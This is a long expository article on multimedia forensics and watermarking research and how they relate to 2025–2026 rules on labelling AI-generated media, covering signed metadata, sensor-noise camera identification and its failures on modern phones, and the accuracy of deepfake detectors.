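# Multimedia forensics, watermarking research and AI content provenance policy

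## Two research communities and the rules on AI-generated media

Multimedia forensics is the study of where a photograph, recording or video came from and whether anyone has altered it. In digital watermarking, a related field, researchers hide signals in media so that a detector can find them later. Both fields took shape in the 1990s, and their early users were record companies, film studios, police forces and courts. Since 2023 legislators and technology companies have taken up the same techniques to tell people which pictures, sounds and texts came from an AI system. They usually call the information they want to preserve provenance, meaning where a media file came from and how it has changed.

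The researchers therefore started work long before the lawmakers did. How much of their experience reached the people who wrote the new rules is harder to determine and differs by technique.

### From copy protection to forensics

Watermarking grew out of the fight against piracy. In the late 1990s people began to swap MP3 files over peer-to-peer networks and copy films from DVDs, and each copy was as good as the original. Encryption protects a film only until someone decrypts it to watch it. *Information Forensics and Security*, a retrospective by ten researchers (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023), describes watermarking as a second line of defence behind encryption. The mark is part of the picture or sound, so it remains after decryption, and a player could detect it and block copying. Two industry groups, one for DVDs and one for music, considered copy-control schemes of this kind,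 but neither scheme was widely adopted. Watermarks were more successful in more modest uses, such as tracing a leaked film to the cinema it came from and measuring radio and television audiences.

The people doing this work came from signal processing, digital communications, video coding and the study of perception, and at first they had no journal of their own. They met at specialist events such as the Information Hiding Workshop, first held in Cambridge, England, in 1996, and later conferences on watermarking and multimedia security. In 2003 a call for papers from a general signal-processing journal drew enough submissions to fill three special issues. Volunteers in the Signal Processing Society of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, then planned a permanent home for the field. In 2006 they launched the journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and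 Security* and a technical committee. The first IEEE Workshop on Information Forensics and Security (WIFS) met in London in 2009.

Examiners have analysed recordings and images as evidence since the 1980s, but Barni and colleagues date multimedia forensics as a research field to the late 1990s, when personal digital devices spread. Its two main problems were working out which device took a picture and finding out whether and where someone had manipulated it. In *Information Forensics*, a survey of the field's first decade, Stamm, Wu and Liu (2013) described the aim more broadly as establishing "who has done what, when, where, and how".

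The two communities shared people and methods. The winners of a forensics competition that the IEEE ran in 2013 used techniques for detecting secret messages hidden in images. Forensics researchers took from watermarking the habit of assuming an opponent and the distinction between security (resistance to deliberate attacks on a mark) and robustness (survival of ordinary processing such as compression). The first deepfake videos appeared in autumn 2017, and interest in forensics moved from police laboratories to companies such as Facebook and Google.

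### Signals put in and traces left behind

A watermarking researcher can prepare a file before it goes out, while a forensic examiner has to work with whatever arrives. The field's terms for this difference, "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", come from a study of laser printers, which leave faint bands across the page. A team at Purdue University showed that image analysis could identify a printer from its banding, an intrinsic signature that nobody had put there on purpose. The team then created an extrinsic signature by controlling the banding so that the page carried extra information, such as the date and time of printing.

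An extrinsic signal requires the maker of the camera, printer or AI model to cooperate in advance. Intrinsic traces don't require this cooperation, but they can become less reliable as technology changes. Barni and colleagues note that phones now process their pictures so heavily that many older assumptions about camera traces no longer hold.

Current policy draws mainly on signed metadata, invisible watermarks and perceptual hashes, with passive forensics as a fallback. To see how they differ, suppose a driver asks an AI image generator for a photograph of a car with a crushed door and sends the result to an insurance company.

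**Signed metadata** is information attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. The generator writes a short record stating that AI made the picture, with which system and when, and signs it with a cryptographic key. The insurer's software checks the signature, and the check fails if the driver has tampered with the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its signed record is called a "manifest", and the public name for the system is Content Credentials. Older photo metadata, such as the Exif data that cameras write, has no signature, so anyone can rewrite it. But the driver can get around signed metadata by taking a screenshot, because the new file will have no manifest. A valid signature also doesn't make a picture truthful. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*,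 a Microsoft study, that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

**An invisible watermark** is a signal in pixels, sound or words that a detector can find but people do not notice. To mark an image, the generator slightly changes pixel values across the whole image in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Because the mark is part of the picture, it has a fair chance of surviving a screenshot. An insurer checking a claim photo still has to know which detector to use, since one company's detector generally cannot read another company's mark.

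**A perceptual hash** identifies an image without altering it. The company behind the generator computes a short code from the image's broad features and stores it in a database. When the insurer submits its copy, the company computes the code again and looks for a match. The code should stay the same, or nearly so, after resizing or recompression, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The song-recognition app Shazam works on this principle, and YouTube uses related methods to find copyrighted material in uploads. Young and colleagues judge the technique unsuitable for high-confidence verification and expensive at scale, but useful to investigators working by hand. Policy texts often call a perceptual hash a "fingerprint", which can cause confusion because forensic researchers use the same word for the noise pattern of a camera's sensor.

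**Passive forensics** means inferring a file's origin or editing from traces left unintentionally. If the driver chose a generator that adds no mark and keeps no database, passive forensics is the insurer's only remaining option. An examiner can look for the sensor noise a real camera would have left, statistical oddities typical of image generators, or inconsistent shadows and reflections. The result is a judgement of probability. Barni and colleagues warn that machine-learning detectors do poorly on images from generators absent from their training data.

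Watermark and forensic detectors make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of items without the watermark or forensic trace that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of items with it that the detector misses. If a detector is tested on 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 watermarked AI images, and it flags 10 of the photographs and misses 50 of the AI images, its false positive rate is 1% and its false negative rate is 5%.

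Improving one of the two rates worsens the other. In the simplest design, the detector multiplies each value in the file by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold *T*. Raising *T* puts fewer honest customers under suspicion but lets more fakes through, and lowering it does the opposite. A single "accuracy" figure for a detector is therefore nearly useless without both rates. For a watermark detector, "yes" means that one particular mark is present. By that standard, "no" is the correct output for a rival company's AI image that lacks the mark.

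### The rules now in force

The European Union's central provision is Article 50(2) of the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties to follow later. Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Providers must mark any synthetic audio, images, video or text their systems produce in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as made or altered by AI. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art.

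The duty covers less than its wording suggests. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it does not apply to source code, very short strings of characters, messages that pass only between machines, or intermediate material in closed industrial settings such as film production. AI that only assists with standard editing is also exempt. Visible labels fall under a separate duty in Article 50(4), which requires those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that they have done so. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty.

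Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, and the European Commission describes the role of its AI Office as limited. But the AI Office is responsible where the same company supplies both the AI system and its underlying general-purpose model, as with the best-known chatbots.

Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on sale before that day four more months to adapt without disrupting the market.

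That second deadline, 2 December 2026, held. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that day that the grace period had expired and mentioned no enforcement action. Some press coverage overstated the law. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce, which overlooks the exemptions. Gábor (2026) announced an end to trickery with AI in the Hungarian headline *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*. At least one large provider, Anthropic, had set out how it would mark Claude's text well before the deadline, as Uuk (2026) reported in August in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

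The Act leaves the choice of technique open. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the EU Code; Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means and may face more questions from regulators. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, and 103 of these had signed the section for providers. Those 103 include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as the Barcelona Provincial Council.

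Signatories must generally mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only in passages of at least 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Signatories must also offer a detector, usually free and open to the public. Perceptual hashes are optional and not sufficient on their own. Passive forensics is also optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to satisfy Article 50(2). Of the two research communities' methods, only watermarking has become a working requirement for much of the industry.

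The Code requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples but sets no figure. Bontcheva and colleagues define the error rate as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated, which, read literally, covers false positives but not false negatives.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users and does not cover text. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, describes the core duty as embedding provenance data that is hard to remove, including the system used and the date, in AI-made photos, video and audio. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. Later phases extend the Act first to large online platforms, which must let users see provenance information, and then to makers of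 phones and cameras, whose devices must record it at capture. The EU's marking duty includes no equivalent requirement for cameras.

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect earlier than either, on 1 September 2025. AI services must put visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, and must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for that hidden label and tell users what they find. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

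| Date | Rule | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50(2), AI Act | Providers of AI systems new to the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | California, first phase | Large generative AI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 50(2), AI Act | Providers of systems on the EU market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California, second phase | Large online platforms |
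| 2 February 2027 | EU Code, interoperable watermark detection | Signatories to the provider section |
| 2028 | California, third phase | Makers of phones and cameras |

### When research can be said to have shaped a rule

Rules and research now share a good deal of vocabulary. Bontcheva and colleagues define forensic detection partly as the search for an "intrinsic signal signature", which is close to the Purdue team's phrase for printer bands. They also require tests against the "analogue hole", a term from the copy-protection years for playing something through a screen or speaker and re-recording it. Similar wording alone does not prove that the research influenced the rules, because a drafter can pick up a term from a vendor's brochure or an earlier law without knowing the findings originally associated with it.

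Participation in drafting a rule is better evidence of researchers' influence on it. The European Commission records that academic experts and developers of marking techniques took part in drafting the EU Code, alongside AI companies and civil society groups. This shows that researchers could contribute, but not whose advice was adopted.

Citations, where they exist, can help identify the research behind a rule. The AI Office commissioned expert studies for the Code, and the drafters considered them. But the Code cites unnamed "scientific reports" for the view that no single marking technique is enough, so readers cannot trace that claim to particular research.

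The Code's requirements count for more than what its preamble acknowledges. They are fairly easy to identify, because "will" marks a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones. A research finding that appears only under "encouraged" has had a weak effect at best. Changes between drafts are also informative. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Freshfields, found that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, and that the final version made it one option among several. The change alone does not show who persuaded the drafters to make it.

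The strongest evidence that research influenced a rule is that the rule addresses a problem researchers had already documented. Young and colleagues, for example, note, citing earlier studies, that text watermarks are unreliable in short passages and vulnerable to paraphrasing. The Code exempts text under 200 tokens and lets signatories restrict access to text detectors while reliability remains low. Such a specific provision is unlikely to be a coincidence, although engineers at the AI companies could have supplied the same knowledge from their own products.

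Participants' own accounts need checking against the dates. Maxwell reported that Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law, said in August 2026 that marking was "now a global standard really because of my bill". But the EU's AI Act, which set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its marking duty, was already in force when California's governor signed the bill in September 2024. California first chose 1 January 2026 and later moved its start to the European date, so on timing, at least, the EU influenced California.

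## Identifying cameras and edits from traces in the image

Suppose the insurer receives a photograph of a crushed car door that has no manifest, no watermark and no match in any AI company's database. The file can still hold evidence of its history. When a camera takes a photograph, light passes through a lens and a colour filter onto a sensor, and software turns the readings into colours and compresses the result. Each stage alters the picture slightly and in a regular way. An examiner can look for these regular patterns or for places where they break off.

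### From the lens to the JPEG file

A lens bends red, green and blue light by slightly different amounts, so sharp edges have faint coloured fringes that widen towards the corners of the frame. *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (Tian, 2025) lists such aberrations among the features researchers use to identify cameras. The fringes can also expose an edit, because a door pasted in from another photograph may have fringes that point the wrong way for its new position.

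A camera's sensor measures only brightness. A mosaic of tiny filters lets each pixel record red, green or blue, and the camera's software fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore calculated. For example, if a camera fills in a missing green value by averaging four green neighbours with values of 98, 100, 102 and 104, the result is 101. The same relation recurs across the whole picture, in a grid that repeats every two pixels, and resizing or retouching a region tends to break it.

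Manufacturers use different formulas for this interpolation, so it can also point to a camera model. In *Source Camera Identification*, a review of 100 publications, Klier and Baier date the approach to 2004. They report that a later version used up to 80 features and identified the correct model just over 90% of the time. These methods choose the most likely model from a known list and cannot distinguish between two phones of the same model.

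The camera then compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, called coefficients, which measure how strongly different patterns of light and dark are present. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. A larger step size gives a smaller file but a rougher picture.

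An edit usually means a second compression, and the two rounds of rounding interfere with each other. Suppose the camera used a step of 5 for one coefficient. When an editing program opens the file, that coefficient can only be a multiple of 5. Someone retouches the picture and saves it with a finer step of 3, so the program divides by 3 and rounds again:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
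| Value after the first compression | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Number in the second file | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The numbers 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur. A histogram of this coefficient over thousands of blocks will have gaps there, whereas a picture compressed only once, with a step of 3, would fill every position. In real files the gaps are nearly empty rather than empty, because the program also rounds the pixel values between the two compressions. If the second step is coarser than the first, the histogram has alternating tall and short bars. With a step of 2 followed by a step of 3, for example, the old values 2 and 4 both become 1, but only the old value 6 becomes 2.

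The gaps can help to reveal an edit and locate it. If someone pastes in a door from another picture, its blocks rarely line up with the old grid, so the gaps appear everywhere except around the door.

A second compression is weak evidence of dishonesty, though, because people often recompress photographs when they rotate them, crop them or send them through messaging apps. If both compressions use the same quantization step, the second may leave hardly any trace. Social networks also routinely shrink and recompress uploads, so honest and doctored photographs alike have been compressed several times. Barni and colleagues observe that methods built on an explicit model of the camera mostly fail when the model's assumptions don't hold, and that this is normal on social networks. An insurer who can demand the original file is therefore much better placed to detect edits than a journalist with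 a copy from someone's feed.

### The sensor noise pattern

The trace that made the field's reputation comes from the sensor. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, a textbook chapter by one of the method's inventors, explains its physical cause. Pixels vary slightly in size and silicon is never perfectly uniform, so some pixels always respond a little more strongly to light than their neighbours. The technical name is photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. The usual model of a picture is

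I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

where I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded and K is a grid of small numbers, one for each pixel. The noise term covers everything that changes from shot to shot. If a pixel's K is 0.01, it reads 1% too high. It will report 202 where the true brightness is 200, and 50.5 where it is 50. In a completely black picture the effect vanishes.

The pattern is very faint. Fridrich's figure for an evenly lit, mid-grey picture implies a typical deviation of about 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. But a sensor has millions of pixels, and even two cameras of the same model have statistically independent patterns. The pattern is also stable over time and survives ordinary compression.

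To estimate K, an examiner needs several pictures known to come from the camera. A denoising filter produces a smoothed version of each one, and the examiner subtracts this from the original. What remains, the noise residual W, contains the sensor pattern multiplied by the brightness of the scene, along with random noise and leftover bits of edges and texture. Dividing W by I would give a rough reading of K from a single picture. Fridrich derives the best way to combine many such readings, which is, for each pixel,

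K̂ = sum of (W × I) ÷ sum of (I × I)

with both sums running over all the pictures. Take a pixel whose true K is 0.01. In three pictures its brightness is 100, 200 and 150, so without other noise its residuals would be 1, 2 and 1.5. Noise changes them to 3, 1 and 2. The estimate is (300 + 200 + 300) ÷ (10,000 + 40,000 + 22,500), or about 0.011, which is close to the truth although each individual reading was some way off.

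The formula gives bright pictures more weight because the pattern is stronger in them. Out-of-focus photographs of a bright, cloudy sky are ideal. According to Fridrich, about 20 ordinary pictures can be enough, or roughly half as many pictures of the sky. Colour interpolation and compression also leave regular patterns, which every camera of a given model shares. The examiner removes most of these by subtracting the average of each row and column from the estimate, K̂. The method depends on this step because any shared pattern left in K̂ will make different cameras look alike.

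The examiner can now test the disputed picture. Multiplying K̂ by that picture's brightness gives the pattern this camera would have left in it, and the examiner compares this prediction with the picture's actual residual. The comparison uses correlation, a number that is near zero for unrelated patterns and rises as two patterns go up and down together. A computer slides one pattern across the other and calculates the correlation at every position. If the camera took the picture, there should be a sharp peak where the two line up. The usual score, the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), measures how far this peak stands out:

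PCE = (correlation at the peak)² ÷ average of (correlation)² away from the peak

By convention, a score above 60 counts as a match.

That threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which used more than a million Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras of about 150 models. The test matched 97.62% of pictures to the right camera. It produced a false match in 0.0024% of comparisons with a wrong camera, or about one in 42,000.

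Few forensic methods have error rates measured on this scale. However, these rates apply to checking one picture against one suspected camera. If the police searched a database of a million cameras for the source of a single picture, the same rate would produce about 24 false matches.

The sample was also easier than casework. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, point out that people upload their best photographs to Flickr, so badly exposed ones were rare. They ran the same algorithm on 8,400 pictures from 28 phones. With normal exposure, it recognised every camera and made false matches in 0.08% of comparisons. With underexposed pictures, false matches rose to 0.54%, which they consider unacceptable in most forensic work. With overexposed ones, it missed about one true match in six. Nobody can check the 2009 data for similar effects because the images are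 no longer available.

### Phones that compute their pictures

The model I = I₀(1 + K) + noise describes a camera that takes one exposure and processes it lightly. A current phone may combine several exposures taken a fraction of a second apart, shift parts of them to compensate for a shaking hand, blur the background and sharpen a face. This processing, called computational photography, can move pixels away from the sensor positions that recorded them, which causes the test to miss true matches. It can also add patterns that many phones share, which cause false matches.

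Until about 2020, most of the worry was about missed matches. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, collected more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 recent phone models and 25 camera models, and compared each picture with other people's devices of the same model. Many models, including most iPhones, behaved as the older research predicted. But at the usual threshold, the false positive rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for 12-megapixel pictures from the Samsung Galaxy S10 and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30. For Huawei's Mate 20 Pro, the rate was 27.4% at 20 megapixels and zero at 40.

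Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because on several models, pictures from the wrong device often scored higher than the typical picture from the right one.

Problems with the data account for part of this result. Montibeller, Asiku and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on some Leaks in PRNU-based Source Attribution*, re-examined the collection, traced several of the false matches to mislabelled devices, and found that some missed matches involved pictures that other software had already processed. The Fujifilm figure is harder to explain this way because the camera writes its serial number into each file, so Iuliani and colleagues could confirm that the cameras were different.

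Researchers have since traced other cases to the artificial background blur in Apple's portrait mode and to a pattern that Adobe's software adds when it develops raw camera files. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) summarise this work in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* and report that the global versions of the Galaxy S9 and S10 families put the same diagonal pattern into every ordinary photograph. The pattern is stronger than the sensor noise. Related patterns appear in cheaper Galaxy models, including one released in 2025.

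They found that the false matches from the expensive models disappear if the examiner has the phone and takes the reference pictures in its raw format, which skips most of the processing. In their test of one Galaxy S10, 94% of the phone's own pictures still matched. This method does not work when the police have only a suspect's online photographs, or when the phone cannot save raw files.

The newest test is more encouraging about the sensor and less so about the standard score. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 pictures from 30 phones, all iPhone 17 Pro Max, Galaxy S25 Ultra or Pixel 10 Pro models. To hold false matches to 5%, they had to raise the score's threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the phone and its software version. On one version of the iPhone's software, only 11.2% of true matches then passed.

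To cancel out most of the shared pattern, they compare the disputed picture with the suspected phone and with other phones of the same model and software version, then subtract the other phones' average score from the suspected phone's score. If the suspected phone scores 500 and the others average 450, the corrected score is 50. On the same iPhone software, this correction raised the share of true matches that passed from 11.2% to 93.8%, so the individual sensor pattern must still be present.

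The method is not yet ready for casework, as Loison and colleagues acknowledge. Their groups had at most six phones each, and their score assumes that the true source is among the candidates, which the police often cannot know. The 5% false positive rate is also about two thousand times the rate reported in 2009. The gains were uneven, and on one version of the Galaxy's software the corrected score still missed more than half of the true matches.

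AI-generated pictures cause another kind of false match. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the noise patterns of 22 phones. No camera took these pictures, so they should have matched none of the phones. At the usual threshold, however, every ChatGPT picture matched every phone, and the false positive rate for Firefly was 61%. The cause was an anomaly in the corner of the generated images, and cropping everything to the central 512 by 512 pixels removed all the false matches. The sample was small and the phones were old, but an examiner who followed the standard procedure without cropping could have attributed a synthetic picture of a crime to an innocent person's phone.

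### Deliberate deception

None of the failures so far required bad intent. Counter-forensics is the study of deliberate attempts to mislead the examiner, by removing a trace or planting a false one. The pattern is robust enough to survive compression, but that doesn't mean it is secure against such attempts.

Anyone with enough of a person's photographs can estimate their camera's sensor pattern, which has no secret key to protect it, as a watermark can. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, accept that a forger could use the estimate to frame the camera's owner, and they developed ways for an examiner to expose the forgery. A forger might instead want to discredit the method in general, and *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (2020) notes that a few successful forgeries might be enough to do so.

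The same paper identifies a privacy risk. An estimated sensor pattern retains information about the photographs used to estimate it, and a test can sometimes establish whether a particular picture was among them. A police database of camera patterns would therefore hold information about people's photographs as well as their sensors.

Other researchers have worked on suppressing the pattern to keep photographers anonymous, which could protect a whistleblower. So a failed match doesn't prove that a camera did not take a picture, and a successful one doesn't rule out forgery. In most investigations, an examiner will need to know who had access to the suspect's pictures and how the disputed file reached the police.

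### Police work and courts

Researchers considered courtroom use early on. According to Klier and Baier's review, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler ran their large test so that the results could serve as admissible evidence. Under the Daubert standard, US federal judges consider, among other things, whether an expert's technique has been tested and how often it errs. Martin and colleagues say the 2009 study established the version of the method that courts accept. Iuliani and colleagues cite *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 case in the federal court for southern Alabama, as an example of the method's use in evidence.

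Police forces use the method more widely than reported cases might suggest. The Netherlands Forensic Institute developed a program for it, PRNU Compare Professional, and the Italian company Amped sells another. Marco Fontani, one of the three people who raised the alarm in 2020, was a product manager at Amped. Barni and colleagues report that investigators apply the test to web accounts as well as to seized devices. Two accounts whose pictures share a sensor pattern probably belong to the same person, or at least to people who share a phone.

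Much of this work concerns child abuse. Van Houten (2011), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, told American forensic scientists that sensor noise could link cases across large collections of images. But investigators are short of time, and *Media source similarity hashing (MSSH)* (Klier and Baier, 2025) reports that they often resort to searching file metadata for a camera model that a suspect owns, even though this is slow and error-prone, and a suspect can defeat it by deleting the metadata.

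The error rate that helped get the method admitted in court, one false match in 42,000, came from cameras sold before 2009. Klier and Baier found that every article with proper error rates for checking a suspected camera relied on obsolete collections of pictures. An expert who quotes the 1-in-42,000 rate for a picture from a recent Galaxy phone is using a figure for different technology. A more defensible opinion would rest on tests with several other phones of the same model, running the same software. Martin and colleagues expect both the prosecution and the defence to use such studies.

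### Camera traces and the rules on AI media

This research is useful for policy on AI media because it provides evidence about files nobody marked, including output from AI systems whose makers ignore the law and the many photographs that predate it. It can also help show that a picture is genuine. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, suggests using sensor noise to confirm the work of a photographer who has already published trusted images, and to find local tampering in it. An insurer could similarly check a customer's photograph by asking for 20 others from the same phone.

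Even a correct match doesn't prove that the damage in a photo is real. If the customer displays an AI-generated picture of a crushed door on a good screen and photographs the screen, the phone's sensor will leave its pattern in the photo, so the photo will match the phone even though the damage is fictional.

The work is also hard to do in bulk. Farid writes in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI* that some passive techniques need a person to pick out matching points on objects and their shadows, which makes them impractical for the volume of daily uploads. Matching sensor noise doesn't require this manual step, but it does require reference pictures from the right camera, which a platform doesn't have when a stranger uploads a file. For an unmarked picture with no candidate camera, the remaining option is usually a neural network trained to recognise synthetic images.

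The main rules on AI media do not use the traces that cameras automatically leave in images. The EU and China rely on marks that AI companies add to their output, and California will require phone and camera manufacturers to add provenance data. The EU Code comes closest to using camera traces, because its definition of optional forensic detection is broad enough to include sensor noise.

The drafters had good reason to depart from the research on this technique. Article 50(2) is about linking a picture to an AI system, whereas a sensor pattern can link it to a camera, and the companies bound by the article can mark their output before it leaves their servers. The method's failures on recent phones would also have made it a poor basis for a legal duty. It is better suited to individual disputes, where someone can obtain the original file and the phone, and has time to test other phones of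 the same model.

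## Detecting synthetic media without a mark

An insurer with an unmarked picture and no phone to test can still run the file through a learned detector, a neural network that estimates how likely a picture is to be synthetic. The detector needs only the file, so a platform could use it on every upload. But it can recognise only patterns learned from its training examples, so it may miss pictures from the new image generators that companies keep releasing.

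### How a detector learns

Developers train a neural network on a large set of pictures that they have labelled real or fake, without specifying what distinguishes the two. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers, which it uses to turn each picture's pixels into a probability *p* that the picture is fake. A formula called the loss penalises wrong answers. For a fake picture the loss is usually −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. For a real picture it is −ln(1 − *p*). The training program calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch of pictures.

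Some detectable traces come from the way generators work. Many generators compute a small grid of values and then enlarge it. In the simplest kind of enlargement, each value fills a block of two by two pixels, so a row beginning 40, 60 becomes 40, 40, 60, 60. Later steps smooth the result, but neighbouring pixels remain related in a pattern that repeats across the picture, much like the one colour interpolation leaves in a camera's output. Barni and colleagues call the traces of the generation process "artificial fingerprints".

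*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) surveys several other signals that detectors can use. A face swap can leave a faint seam where the new face meets the old head. Developers can train a network to find such seams without using any forgeries, by blending each training photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself. Another method uses a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, to turn a picture into noise and then rebuild it. The rebuilt picture tends to match the original more closely if the original came from a diffusion model than if it was a photograph.

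A network can lower its training loss by using any difference between the real and fake examples, whether or not it has to do with AI. If all the real pictures in a training set are JPEGs and all the fakes are in another format, the network can do very well by recognising JPEG compression. Miyachi and Uys report that later analysis found shortcuts of this kind, in compression and resolution, in GenImage, a widely used set of more than a million images. Even a trace of AI generation may be specific to one generator. A new generator that enlarges its grid differently will leave a different pattern, which the network hasn't been trained to detect.

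Researchers usually measure the drop in a detector's performance using AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real pictures score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs of a fake and a real picture, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

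A well-known early detector was trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated face videos. In a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub, whose results Miyachi and Uys reproduce, its AUC was 0.52 on fakes from one newer face-swapping program and 0.57 on fakes from another. The seam-finding method reached 0.96 and 0.76. But when the testers shrank the pictures to 128 pixels, its average AUC across the two programs fell to 0.36, so it usually rated a real picture as more likely to be fake than a manipulated one.

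### Government programmes and a public contest

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began funding forensic detection on a large scale before deepfakes existed. Its Media Forensics programme, MediFor, started in 2016 and aimed to build a single automated platform to assess the integrity of any photograph or video. The platform would combine traces in the pixels, physical evidence such as shadows, and contradictions with known facts about the scene.

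The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested detection systems in annual evaluations from 2017, first called the Nimble Challenge and later the Media Forensics Challenge. Teams received unlabeled files and returned a score for each one. Some tasks also required them to map the altered pixels or identify the pictures used in a composite. People made most of the fakes with editing software, though the 2018 round added a task on AI-generated images. NIST allowed systems to decline files they were not designed for and recorded how often they did so. Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without that rate, because a detector can raise its accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

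DARPA's next programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to 2024. DARPA argued that forgers could defeat purely statistical detectors with little extra effort, so the programme looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. An examiner needs to find only one such error, so a forger has to get every detail right. Barni and colleagues describe the same shift in academic research, which they attribute to attackers' ability to remove low-level traces by adding carefully designed noise. The examiner's advantage shrinks, however, as generators stop making such mistakes.

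The best-known public test was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook organised with Microsoft and several universities. Facebook filmed more than 3,000 paid actors and made over 100,000 clips from the footage, many with swapped faces. It offered $1 million in prizes, and more than 2,000 participants entered. They could check their progress on a public test set made from the same kind of footage, but the final ranking depended on 10,000 hidden clips, about half of them from the internet.

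In the results Facebook published in June 2020, the best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the hidden clips, half of which were fake, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The two figures belong to different entrants, although people often quote them as one model's drop in accuracy. Seferbekov had ranked fourth on the public test, so his own drop was probably similar. The change in ranking also shows that the public scores were a poor guide to which detector was best.

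### Deepfakes that people had doubts about

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses material that was already circulating, whereas Facebook made most of its fakes itself, with methods it chose. The material came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the general public, could submit suspicious media, and from posts that users of X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

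Seven people labelled the items by searching for the original source, consulting professional fact-checks and looking for signs such as lips out of sync with speech. They excluded items whose authenticity they could not determine. Chandra and colleagues then ran nine openly available detectors, three for each medium, on this collection and on the test data from each detector's original publication. AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 on the original test data. On the new collection, the highest was 0.63, for a video detector, and most were close to 0.5.

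Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for the three video models give an average fall of about 41%. Either figure understates the loss in performance, because a detector whose AUC falls from 1 to 0.5 can no longer tell real from fake better than chance.

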